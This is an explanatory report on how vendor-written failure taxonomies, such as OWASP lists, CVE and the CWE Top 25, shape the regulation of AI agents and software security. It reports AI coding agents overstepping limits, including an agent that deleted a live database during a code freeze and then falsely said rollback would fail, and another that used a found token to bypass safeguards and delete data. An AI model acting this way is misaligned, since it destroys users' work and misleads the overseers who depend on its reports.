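# Vendor-written failure taxonomies and the regulation of AI agents

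## What a failure taxonomy is and how it can shape rules

A failure taxonomy is a shared set of named categories for sorting failures, weaknesses or attacks. Software security has relied on such lists since 1999, when engineers began giving each known flaw a common identifier. Since 2025, security firms and AI developers have been writing similar lists for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or browsing. Testers use the lists to decide what to look for, buyers use them to decide what to ask about, and some of the categories have ended up in legislation. Many of the authors also have a commercial interest. Mitigation vendors sell products or services meant to prevent, detect or test for the failures, and agent developers build or sell the AI models or agents that fail. Whether those interests influence the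 categories is an open question that is hard to test.

### One deletion, filed several ways

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was experimenting with a coding agent made by Replit. Lemkin had put the project under a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that an attacker was involved.

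People disagreed about how to classify the event. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its "Top 10" lists of security risks, treated it as a security matter. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives the "Replit meltdown" as its example of Rogue Agents, the last of ten categories. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, treated it as a design error. He wrote that it "should never be possible", and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. The technology news site The Stack leaned toward user error, since Replit's quick-start guide describes the rollback function that Lemkin believed was unavailable. Its writer also came close to saying there had been no incident, only a social media storm over a pet project.

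Two public registers do list it as an incident. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, software classified the event under "lack of capability or robustness" and marked it unintentional. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, also relies on automatic labels. Its entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), calls the event an incident because of harm to property and cites "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data.

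Who is expected to fix a failure depends on how it is labelled. If the deletion is a security risk, customers buy controls that watch or restrain agents. If it is a design error, Replit rebuilds its product, and if it is a user error, Lemkin learns to use the product properly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that agent incidents arise from a chain of causes, so several labels can be correct at once. The paper distinguishes system factors (how developers built the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information it had) and cognitive errors (how it misread the situation or chose badly). Under that scheme, the lack of separation between development and live data is a system factor, the agent's power to delete is a contextual factor, and whatever led it to issue the command is a cognitive error. Where a cause fits more than one category,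 the paper advises analysts to pick the one that best helps them find a fix. That is sensible for an investigator, but it makes the label depend on which fixes the analyst has in mind, and a firm that sells a fix always has its own in mind.

Such deletions still happen. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim from September 2026 that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project. In another case, an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

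### What the lists are lists of

Published lists differ in what a single entry stands for, and Lemkin's database fits some kinds of list much better than others.

| Kind of list | What one entry is | Familiar example | Where the Replit deletion would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses | A type of flaw that can occur in many products, such as missing input checks | Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | No separation between development and live data |
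| Vulnerabilities | A specific exploitable flaw in a specific product | Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) | Arguable: Replit had a flaw to fix, but nobody exploited it |
| Attack techniques | A method that an attacker uses | MITRE ATT&CK | Nowhere |
| Risks | Something harmful that could happen | OWASP Top 10 lists | Rogue Agents |
| Events | Something that did happen, or nearly did | Public incident registers | One incident |

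The best-known technique against agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the input or content that a model reads, causing it to act against its operator's or user's wishes. A catalog of such techniques could be complete and accurate yet have no category for a no-adversary failure, which is a harmful action by an agent that no attacker triggered. Counts also don't carry over from one kind of list to another. A hundred documented techniques do not imply a hundred harmful events, and a single weakness may lie behind thousands of events or none.

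Lists of events also raise the difficulty of deciding what counts as an incident. An incident is an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm, but definitions differ on whether the harm must have occurred. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that most policy definitions require realized harm, a consequence that a real party suffered. Some public databases also accept near misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not. If a law requires companies to report incidents, its definition becomes the reporting threshold, the legal test an event must meet before a company has to report it. It is hard to say whether a database that was lost and then recovered meets such a test.

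Sidhu and colleagues also separate taxonomies of causes from taxonomies of harms. They think having various taxonomies is useful, because a register can store several labels for one event. They worry more about inconsistent definitions, because definitions determine legal obligations. That view seems right for a register, but it is less reassuring for a statute or a purchasing contract, which tends to have room for only one taxonomy.

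### How a category becomes a rule

A failure category can become a rule in roughly five steps. First, somebody names the category, which lets researchers count cases. Testers then build tools and benchmarks to detect it. Next, officials cite it in guidance, where the counts and tests make it easy to defend. Finally, somebody writes it into a standard, contract or law, and organizations must then spend money on it whether or not it causes much of their trouble. The steps can overlap or change order, and sometimes a product comes before the count.

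The term "model serialization attack" has followed most of this path. Developers share an AI model by saving it to a file, which is called serialization. Some file formats, notably Python's Pickle, can carry code that runs when somebody loads the file, so an attacker can hide malware inside a model. In *ModelScan*, written for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a threat-monitoring site run by a security education body, McRee (2025) pointed to new reports of this danger in February 2025.

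Protect AI, a mitigation vendor founded in 2022, released ModelScan, a free scanner for such files, in 2023. Its January 2024 press release announcing a product called Guardian presented both the attack and the remedy. In its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a submission to the White House dated March 15, 2025, the company wrote that its own and other researchers had identified thousands of models with serialization or backdoor attacks on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. It recommended model scanning, continuous monitoring and red teaming (staged attacks that look for flaws), which are close to the three capabilities it lists in its description of itself at the end of the document.

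Nine months later, the category was in federal law. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defense policy act, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a cybersecurity policy that addresses seven named threats to AI systems. Protect AI had opened its submission with four threats: model tampering, data leakage, adversarial prompt injection and supply chain attacks. Congress used the same four terms in the same order, but added model serialization attacks at the start of the list and model extraction and model jailbreaks just before supply chain attacks.

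The resemblance is striking, but it does not show who drafted the statute. Protect AI wrote to the White House, not to Congress, and both texts may draw on vocabulary already common in the trade. The statute does create a standing link to industry by requiring the Department of Defense to adopt "industry-recognized frameworks" and to report on what commercial AI security tools could do for it. The neighboring Section 1513 directs the department to put an AI security framework into its procurement rules and its certification program for contractors, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

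A legislature can also borrow a whole taxonomy by reference. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that has not become law, defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that "a third party" could exploit. Its examples include the attacks described in a report on adversarial machine learning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "or successor publication". If the bill passed, a new edition of that report would therefore change the examples in the statute without a vote. The bill treats safety incidents separately and gives no comparable list for them. Lemkin's deletion might count as a safety incident, but it would not reveal a vulnerability because no third party was involved.

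### What vendor bias would mean

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems, Bowker and Star write that every category favors some point of view and silences another. In the same passage, which the information architect Morville excerpts, they add that this is inescapable and "not an inherently bad thing". If they are right, showing that a security firm's list reflects the firm's point of view proves little, so a charge of bias has to be narrower. Here, "vendor bias" means a tilt in a taxonomy's categories, ranking or boundaries toward its authors' commercial interest, beyond what the evidence on failures supports.

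One can test for vendor bias by comparing the share of attention a list gives each type of failure with that type's share of the harm in records the list's authors did not compile. The two shares will rarely match. If vendors are biased, the mismatch should favor the failures their products address, and it should be smaller in lists by comparable experts with nothing to sell. Without those experts' lists for comparison, every gap in the harm records would look like bias. The test should also allow for foresight, since a good list may include attacks that have not yet hurt anyone.

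Bias could enter a taxonomy in four ways. The most obvious is the choice of categories, because failures that don't fit a category don't get counted. Of the seven threats in Section 1512, only data leakage readily covers an accident, and none covers an agent that wipes a database by mistake. The section's focus on cybersecurity may fully explain this. Ranking can also introduce bias. OWASP's agent list puts Agent Goal Hijack first and Rogue Agents tenth, and a buyer with a limited budget is likely to start at the top, whatever the ranking was meant to show.

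A taxonomy's boundaries are harder to see. HiddenLayer, a mitigation vendor, defines AI security as protection against theft, manipulation, compromise and adversarial attacks, and assigns safe operation to a separate discipline, "Responsible AI". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents as "compromised or malicious", which hardly fits Lemkin's case, although OWASP's leaders used that case as their example. The security firm Tenable (2025) also calls rogue agents compromised, so the wording may well come from the OWASP list rather than from either vendor.

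Finally, a taxonomy can shape rules through the remedy it attaches to a category. Ezell and colleagues describe a prompt injection that makes an agent send private data to a stranger. Better input filtering would help, and so would keeping agents away from websites known to carry malicious text. A taxonomy that names only one of these remedies steers money toward whoever supplies that remedy.

A mitigation vendor gains when a list recognizes more threats, while an agent developer gains when fewer of its failures count as vulnerabilities or reportable incidents. A list biased in the developer's favor would therefore leave out categories and set high thresholds. Some firms, including Microsoft and Amazon, sell both agents and security products. OWASP's review board for the agent list included staff from both companies and the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for agents,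 as well as people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. This mix of members might cancel out their competing interests or only make those interests harder to trace.

Firms that host the data have a stake too. Abdelwahab, writing for the cloud host Railway, describes how an agent found an access token on a customer's machine and used it to delete a live database. Railway's system accepted the deletion request because it was properly authenticated. By that account, the platform worked as designed, though Abdelwahab also admits that the agent bypassed newer safeguards through an old entry point.

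The hypothesis should be that security firms exaggerate whichever failures their products address, including those that aren't attacks. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells mitigation products, including one called Agent Guardian, and a firm that can sell protection against accidents has good reason to count them.

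### Explanations other than bias

Security firms may emphasize attacks because those are the failures they see. Customers call them after a break-in, and their tools are built to detect intruders. A company whose own agent drops a database table is more likely to restore a backup and tell nobody. If this exposure explains the emphasis, a firm's list should change with its caseload, whereas a biased list should change with the products it sells. If a category appears or moves up the list when the firm launches or buys a related product, with no change in the recorded cases, that is evidence of bias. Critics made a similar complaint in 2017 about a draft OWASP category that matched one vendor's product.

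Attacks are also easier to document than accidents. A researcher can stage a prompt injection, record it and publish the steps for others to repeat. An accident happens on somebody's private system, and explaining it takes logs that the owner may not want to share. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases usually lack such material, including the agent's written-out reasoning, or chain of thought. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for recording near misses. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If ease of documentation explains why vendors' lists tilt toward attacks, then lists by academics and public bodies should tilt the same way, and the tilt should fade as accident records improve. If it persisted despite good accident data, and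 only among vendors, it would need another explanation.

Expertise can also tilt a taxonomy toward attacks, because people trained in security write about attackers. If that is the cause, a security researcher at a university should draw up much the same list as one at a vendor. The most useful way to check for bias is therefore to compare how a list ranks different attacks. Security expertise gives an author no general reason to rank the attacks that one product blocks above equally harmful ones that it misses, so a list that consistently does this is better evidence of bias than one that leaves out accidents.

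Even that comparison can mislead, because founders tend to build products around what they already know. Someone who understands malicious model files may start a company that scans for them, and then write about them. The finished list doesn't show whether the concern or the product came first, but dated drafts, public comments and product announcements sometimes can.

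## From 1999: how software security came to count and rank weaknesses

People who write lists of agent failures took many of their habits from ordinary software security. In 1999 MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, began publishing Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalog that gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number. Software makers, scanning tools and customers can use the same number to identify the same flaw. The numbers also make flaws countable, and people later used the catalog as a basis for rankings and federal deadlines. Software vendors write many of the catalog's records.

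### A number, a type and a score

Suppose a researcher finds that the login form of an online-shop program passes whatever visitors type straight to the database, so a stranger can enter commands and copy the customer list. A CVE identifier, made up of a year and a serial number, names this specific flaw in this product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also from MITRE, classifies the flaw by type, here SQL injection (CWE-89). FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

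The basic CVSS score combines two sub-scores, exploitability and impact, as Galhardo, Mell and colleagues explain in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2020). Exploitability depends on where an attacker must be to reach the flaw, what conditions must hold, what access the attacker must already have and whether a victim must act, such as by clicking a link. Impact covers damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The login form would score near the top because anyone on the internet could exploit it without an account. By design, the score doesn't account for where the software runs, so the same flaw gets the same score on a test server and in a hospital.

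CWE had 839 entries in 2020, arranged in four levels from very abstract "pillars" down to specific "variants". An analyst can therefore often file the same flaw correctly at more than one level, which matters a good deal for rankings. The standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which combines the three vocabularies by attaching a severity score and a weakness type to CVE records.

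Most of the funding comes from the government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, pays MITRE to operate CVE, and the department also sponsors the team that runs CWE.

### Vendors that number their own flaws

MITRE relies on a network of organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign most identifiers, as the EU's computer security team, CERT-EU, explains in *CVE*. CISA counted 453 CNAs in 2025. Many are software vendors assigned to cover their own products. When an outsider reports a flaw in such a product, which may now be an AI agent, the vendor usually makes the first decision about whether it is a vulnerability, and then writes the record.

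A decent argument for this arrangement is that CNAs are closest to the products. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) calls them the best placed to classify flaws for that reason, and an outside analyst often has only a short public description to go on. But each record is also a public admission of a flaw, and a vendor that records every small flaw can look worse than one that records few. Vendors therefore have an incentive to undercount, as agent developers do.

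MITRE also acts as a "CNA of last resort" for the program. In this role it can publish records for flaws outside every other authority's scope, including when no appropriate authority is available or willing. It often has little information to work with.

Vendors also help decide which type of weakness a flaw counts as. For the 2025 edition of its best-known ranking, MITRE picked out 9,468 records whose types looked vague or doubtful and asked the 281 CNAs that had published them to check. It got answers from 170 CNAs, covering 2,459 records, or 26% of the total. The CNA with the most records in this group had 1,884, and it often listed both a specific weakness and the broader category above it. The ranking counts every listed type, so this one CNA considerably inflated the counts for broad categories until MITRE removed the duplicates.

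This shows that one participant can shift a ranking without trying to, and that a participant who did try might be hard to spot. It isn't evidence that vendors distorted their records for gain. The CNA had no obvious reason to want broad categories to rank higher, and most of those who didn't answer the email were probably just busy.

### The arithmetic of the Top 25

The ranking in question is the CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses. In 2019 the CWE team adopted a scoring formula that runs on published records, an approach that Security Magazine described as a repeatable, scripted process. The 2025 edition drew on 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. Its formula is:

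Score = F × S × 100

F = (records for this weakness − fewest for any weakness) ÷ (most for any weakness − fewest for any weakness)

S = (average CVSS score for this weakness − lowest CVSS score) ÷ (highest CVSS score − lowest CVSS score)

F is the normalized frequency and S is the normalized average severity. Both should range from 0 to 1, so they appear to count equally.

An invented example shows they don't. Weakness A has 4,000 records and an average severity of 6.0, while weakness B has 400 records and an average severity of 9.5. Counts in the data run from 0 to 4,000 and severity from 3 to 10. A has a frequency of 1 and a severity of 3/7, or 0.43, which gives it a score of about 43. B has a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 6.5/7, or 0.93, which gives it a score of about 9. Even if every B flaw had the maximum severity of 10, B would score only 10.

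Galhardo and colleagues, most of them at NIST, tested whether this happens in the real list. They took the 17,308 CVE records that the NVD had published for 2019, which fell under 124 types of weakness. For every possible list length, they compared the list produced by MITRE's formula with one ranked by frequency alone and another ranked by severity alone. The formula's list never differed from the frequency list by more than three entries, but it differed from the severity list by as many as 23. The formula's top 20 consisted of exactly the 20 most frequent weaknesses and included only one of the ten most severe. They concluded that the equation "highly biases frequency and almost ignores severity".

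Frequency determines the order because it varies much more than severity. A few weaknesses have huge numbers of records and most have very few, so most normalized frequencies are close to zero. Average severities are spread more evenly over a narrower range, so they have less effect when the formula multiplies the two. Galhardo and colleagues also found a smaller error. The formula scales average severity against the lowest and highest scores of individual vulnerabilities, but averages rarely reach those extremes. In their data, normalized severity (S) ran from 0.28 to 0.97 instead of from 0 to 1, which further reduced severity's influence on the ranking.

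Their correction takes the natural logarithm of each count, then the logarithm of the result, and rescales so that the most frequent weakness gets 1. Logarithms shrink the gaps between large numbers. The correction also scales severity against the lowest and highest averages. Changing only the frequency term in the invented example leaves A's score at about 43 but raises B's frequency from 0.1 to 0.85 and its score from 9 to about 79, so B now ranks above A.

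The better order depends on what the list is for. In its methodology, MITRE defends the weight on frequency by arguing that the list should not highlight mistakes developers rarely make. That is more reasonable for someone planning a programming course than for someone deciding which flaw would do the most harm, yet "Most Dangerous" sounds like advice for the latter. The argument also assumes that developers rarely make the mistakes that people rarely report. Weaknesses that are easy to find, or that many researchers are looking for, accumulate records faster than those that are hard to see.

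The same four researchers repeated the criticism in *A Decade of Reoccurring Software Weaknesses* (Gueye, Galhardo and colleagues, 2021). MITRE did not adopt their correction, and the 2025 formula still uses the plain count.

The ranking matches its title poorly because of a multiplication that a publicly funded nonprofit chose, and nothing suggests that a vendor asked for it. A mismatch between a list's order and the severity of the failures on it is therefore weak evidence of commercial influence. The episode also shows the value of publishing a method, since outsiders could find and measure the flaw because both the formula and the records were public.

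### Same formula, different inputs

MITRE has changed the data that goes into the formula. In 2023 it began trying to capture chains, in which one weakness leads to another, by counting both weaknesses (MITRE, 2023). For the 2025 edition it used suggestions from a language model tool developed by Chris Madden of Yahoo to help CNAs find more precise types for flaws.

The team made a bigger change in 2025, when it began counting weakness types as recorded. In earlier years it had converted every record to a simplified set, most recently of 130 weaknesses. If a record's type was not in the set, the team moved the record up to the nearest broader category that was, or dropped it if there was none. CWE-269, improper privilege management, had 219 records under the new approach, but MITRE (2025) calculated that it would have had 633 if the team had still counted its more specific types under it.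 A reader who compared the 2024 and 2025 lists without knowing this could easily mistake the effect of the new method for an improvement in software security.

One way to judge the ranking is to compare it with what attackers do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* reported that cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people view, ranked first in 2025. SQL injection was second, and cross-site request forgery, which tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request, was third. In December 2025, a contributor to a CWE mailing list who signs as Joe checked the list against CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Seven of the 25 weaknesses had no entries in the catalog. Cross-site scripting accounted for seven exploited vulnerabilities, SQL injection for four,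 and cross-site request forgery for none.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because records of known exploitation include only what defenders noticed. MITRE publishes a separate top 10 of the weaknesses behind exploited vulnerabilities, but its ranks are fragile because there are so few cases. The weakness in 11th place had only four records, and MITRE (2025) warns that beyond tenth place a single record can change the order. The choice is therefore between a large dataset of flaws that people reported and a small one of flaws that attackers used. Anyone who ranks agent failures faces the same choice, with far less data on the failures that attackers have used.

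### When a number sets a deadline

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is the clearest example of CVE identifiers having legal force. A directive, BOD 22-01, required federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates and report their progress. According to SecurityWeek, the directive had no penalty for agencies that missed a deadline.

On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, which merges those rules with an older directive on internet-facing systems. Agencies must now set priorities by real-world risk instead of CVSS severity scores (Mascellino, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, 2026). They look at whether the affected system faces the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. Depending on the answers, an agency has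 3, 14 or 60 days to act, or can wait for the next system upgrade, according to an article on the Taiwanese technology site iThome (陳, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, 2026). The three days include weekends.

Agencies soon had to act at that speed. In October 2026 CISA reported that hackers were exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026), published on a Tuesday, reported that agencies had until that Thursday to patch the flaws.

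The directive can also affect private companies. It does not bind contractors directly, but it instructs agencies to review their contracts and identify needed changes, so its requirements may appear in contract terms, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The European Union also relies on CVE identifiers, which form the base of its vulnerability database, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

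The 2026 directive reduced the role of the severity score but not of the CVE identifier. MITRE notes that every vulnerability in the KEV catalog has a CVE record. A flaw without one can't enter the catalog, no matter how many people are exploiting it, so it can't trigger a deadline that way. A CNA's decision about whether something is a vulnerability can therefore affect whether a deadline applies.

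MITRE (2022) explains that the team compiling the Top 25 also removes records that have no severity score, no weakness type, or only labels meaning "other" or "not enough information". The 2025 edition left out records without a score from CVSS version 3.0 or 3.1 as well, because different versions calculate severity differently. Each exclusion makes sense by itself, but together they favor flaws that somebody has already analyzed and that fit an existing type.

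Accidents like the Replit deletion are excluded at a much earlier stage, because CVE lists only flaws that an attacker could exploit. The catalog's designers were building a tool for people who patch software, not trying to hide accidents.

### Who pays and who decides

The U.S. government has always been CVE's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, and in April 2025 this dependence nearly halted the program. MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire and that it would add no new CVEs after April 16 (KrebsOnSecurity, *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). CISA extended the contract late the night before (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The extension lasted 11 months, under a contract worth $57.8 million (CADE, *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*). CISA later said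 the problem had been contract administration, not funding.

During the scare, several longtime members of the CVE Board, which guides the program, announced a nonprofit CVE Foundation to take it over. They wanted to remove what they called "a single point of failure", according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025). In September 2025 CISA argued against any such move, saying that private entities face conflicts of interest and put shareholder value ahead of national security. The objection about shareholders doesn't apply to a nonprofit, and CISA was defending its own role. Conflicts of interest are a fair concern, but they are a concern for the existing board as well.

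Tod Beardsley, a board member formerly at CISA and now at the security firm runZero, calls the board "pretty heavy with U.S.-based software vendors" (runZero, 2026). It has a few researchers and open-source people, but no foreign governments. The attendance list in CVE Board (2025) includes people from Microsoft, Cisco, Intel, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Some of those firms make software that the catalog covers, some sell protection for it, and some do both. CISA holds only three of the 24 seats, counting liaisons, but Beardsley thinks its money already gives it outsized influence.

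The board's minutes from January 2026 record that members worried about how it would look to consider a nominee from an organization that might already have a seat, then voted unanimously to go ahead with the interview (CVE Board, 2026). Members also discussed how to keep people with conflicts of interest out of decisions on complaints. One member asked again to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and the program's secretariat replied that it could not provide it. None of this shows that a vendor has distorted the catalog, but the board has limited power to stop anyone who tries, because it can't read the contract for the program it oversees.

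Funding is now less of a worry. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and the program appears to have moved from discretionary funding to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to unnamed sources cited in Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026).

The governance of CVE remains unsettled. A proposed amendment to the annual defense bill would have placed CVE formally under CISA and replaced its board with one of at most 15 members. CISA's director would have appointed the rotating members, with places for foreign officials, academics and independent researchers alongside industry. Beardsley liked the idea of a board with real authority, but feared that open American control might push other countries to set up their own numbering systems. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted down the rule for considering the whole bill, so it did not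 debate the amendment. In August officials warned that rigid rules could make the program less able to adapt, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*.

In *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), O'Flaherty reported that AI tools now find flaws so quickly that the CVE program had published more than 67,000 CVEs by mid-September 2026, with 96,000 forecast for the year. That month, CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era" with better records and broader participation.

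Experts interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) liked the plan's aims more than the plan itself. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on software identifiers, objected that a large and growing share of new records contain no machine-readable name for the affected product. Without one, a scanning tool can struggle to tell whether a customer has the flawed software. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, a firm that sells vulnerability data, said that CISA could already measure many of the plan's suggested signs of success but doesn't publish the figures.

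## 2017: the OWASP draft category that matched one vendor's product

Vendors sit on CVE's board, but nobody has shown that they misused their seats. In 2017 critics accused the leaders of the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical security risks in web applications, of misusing their positions. The list's April draft contained a new category, "Insufficient Attack Protection", and one of the draft's two authors was an executive of a company that sold such protection. OWASP dropped the category before it published the final edition.

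### How a free list came to be worth money

Mark Curphey founded OWASP in 2001 to give security experts and developers a neutral forum where they could work together. According to ReversingLabs, the mailing list where experts then met was full of vendors' scare stories. Jeff Williams wrote the first Top 10 in 2002 to make people aware of common risks, and OWASP published it in 2003. OWASP has revised the list every three or four years since 2004 and has used the same format for lists about language models and AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (Mello, 2025) reports that the edition proposed in November 2025 put supply chain failures third.

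People soon used the list for more than raising awareness. According to TechBeacon, makers of vulnerability scanners and bug bounty portals, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws, sorted their findings by the list's categories. Tenable, which sponsored OWASP, added checks for the listed risks to its Nessus scanner. Companies measured their web services against the list and sometimes made it a requirement, according to the blogger juerkkil's *OWASP Top 10 2017 draft released*. Scans and audits organized by the list would show customers where they fell short, which gave vendors an argument for selling products that addressed a Top 10 entry.

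The payment card industry went further and wrote the list into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which businesses that handle card data must follow. In *PCI*, a mailing-list post from February 2005, van der Stock welcomed the new standard's explicit mention of the Top 10. The original rule required businesses to test web-facing applications for all ten risks, according to SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS*. In July 2005, MasterCard ordered its approved scanning firms to do the same. It backed down in March 2006 because the firms could not detect the flaws consistently without intrusive tests. After that, they had to find only cross-site scripting and SQL injection.

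The standard's wording then loosened. By 2007, according to the text reproduced in *Application Security* (singhshardul, 2007), it directed firms to follow secure coding guidelines "such as" OWASP's and included its own list of flaws, which was similar to the Top 10. The version in force during the dispute was the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2016). Its requirement 6.5 lists ten entries of its own and directs firms to keep up with current best practices, giving the "OWASP Guide", the CWE Top 25 and the CERT coding rules as examples. It does not name the OWASP Top 10. An assessor could have interpreted that clause to cover a new Top 10 entry, but the standard did not automatically incorporate the list.

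The card companies had also already created a market for products that block attacks. Requirement 6.6, added in 2006, let firms either have their web applications reviewed for flaws or install something in front of them to stop attacks. Firms that take the second option usually install a web application firewall (WAF), which filters traffic before it reaches the application.

### What the draft proposed

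The dispute began with a draft of the *OWASP Top 10* (Williams and Wichers, 2017), which was open for comment until June 30. Williams and Wichers merged two old categories on access control and dropped one on unvalidated redirects to make room for two new ones. One new category, A10, "Underprotected APIs", covered the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The other, A7, "Insufficient Attack Protection", caused most of the anger.

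Under A7, an application should detect attacks and respond to them, not just reject bad input, because an attacker could try again. Its owner should also be able to patch it quickly. Teams that couldn't release a critical fix within a day were to use a "virtual patch", which blocks attempts to exploit a flaw without fixing it. The suggested technologies were web application firewalls (WAFs), OWASP's free AppSensor project, and runtime application self-protection (RASP), which works from inside the running application.

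Williams was co-founder and chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold a RASP product called Contrast Protect. Contrast was also one of 11 firms credited in the draft for providing large datasets. In Contrast Security's *Two New Vulnerabilities added to the OWASP Top 10* (2017), Williams introduced A7 as a "new requirement", called WAFs ineffective and wrote that Contrast Protect "effectively blocks attacks". He also offered Contrast's products as the answer to A10. Speaking to SD Times as the list's creator, however, he described the Top 10 as an awareness document, which is weaker than a requirement.

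The evidence for A7 was thin. Williams and Wichers wrote that the data call, OWASP's public request for statistics, showed that most applications lacked basic abilities to detect and respond to attacks. But Brian Glas, who later analyzed the data for OWASP, recalls in Contrast Security's *Behind-the-Scenes Observations on the 2021 OWASP Top Ten* (2021) that OWASP had asked for counts of 35 specific weakness types. Counts of coding flaws are weak evidence of whether an application would detect an attack.

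A7's rank is harder to criticize. The authors scored each risk from 1 (worst) to 3 on how easy it was to exploit, how common it was and how easy it was to detect. They averaged the three scores and multiplied the average by a score for technical impact, so the lowest result ranked first:

Score for A7 = (1 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 × 2 ≈ 3.3

That is the seventh-lowest score in the draft. Yet Williams and Wichers also wrote that "almost no applications or APIs have such protection", which should have earned A7 a more severe prevalence rating than a middling 2. They reserved a rating of 0 for very widespread problems and gave it only to cross-site scripting. With a 0, A7 would have scored 2 overall, the same as cross-site scripting in third place. If they wanted to push A7 up the list, they passed up an easy way to do it. But most of the commercial value probably came from being on the list at all.

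### Objections and replies

Miessler (2017), who had led other OWASP lists, hated A7 at first. After reading the full entry, he decided it was really about detection and response and called it a "phenomenal addition" with a bad name. On April 13 he added that the draft's promotion of specific companies and products weakened its authority.

juerkkil objected to the category itself. A vulnerability is something an attacker can exploit, and a missing firewall isn't. Consider a website that only hands out fixed pages. A WAF would add nothing to it except another piece of software that could fail. Where a WAF does help, it shields flaws that the developers should fix anyway. Critics boiled the two new categories down to "failure to buy a tool", according to Johansson (2018), in *OWASP Top 10 2017*, a set of slides based on van der Stock's material.

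This objection is right about the word "vulnerability", but the Top 10 is a list of risks, and Williams and Wichers openly mixed attacks, weaknesses and defenses in it. The website with fixed pages is also unusual. Williams told SD Times that applications in the draft's data had an average of 20.5 serious vulnerabilities each. For an application like that, it matters a lot whether anyone notices an attacker probing it for weeks. The need to detect attacks doesn't mean everyone has to buy a product, but TechBeacon expected organizations to find A7 very hard to meet without a WAF or RASP. *Application Self Protection*, from the security-testing firm NetSPI, warned that the entry could affect other regulations.

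Waratek, a competitor that also sold RASP, was among the firms that asked OWASP to remove A7, though it acknowledged that it could presumably benefit from the category. It argued that lacking a product is not a vulnerability "in the classic sense", that OWASP had other lists for controls, and that no vendor should lead a project that appears to benefit it. Waratek's position shows that vendors don't automatically support every category their products address. But Waratek had its own reasons to object, because a rival's founder was writing the rules of its market and its security architect, Giannakidis (2017), had complained that A7 seemed to promote WAFs, a competing technology.

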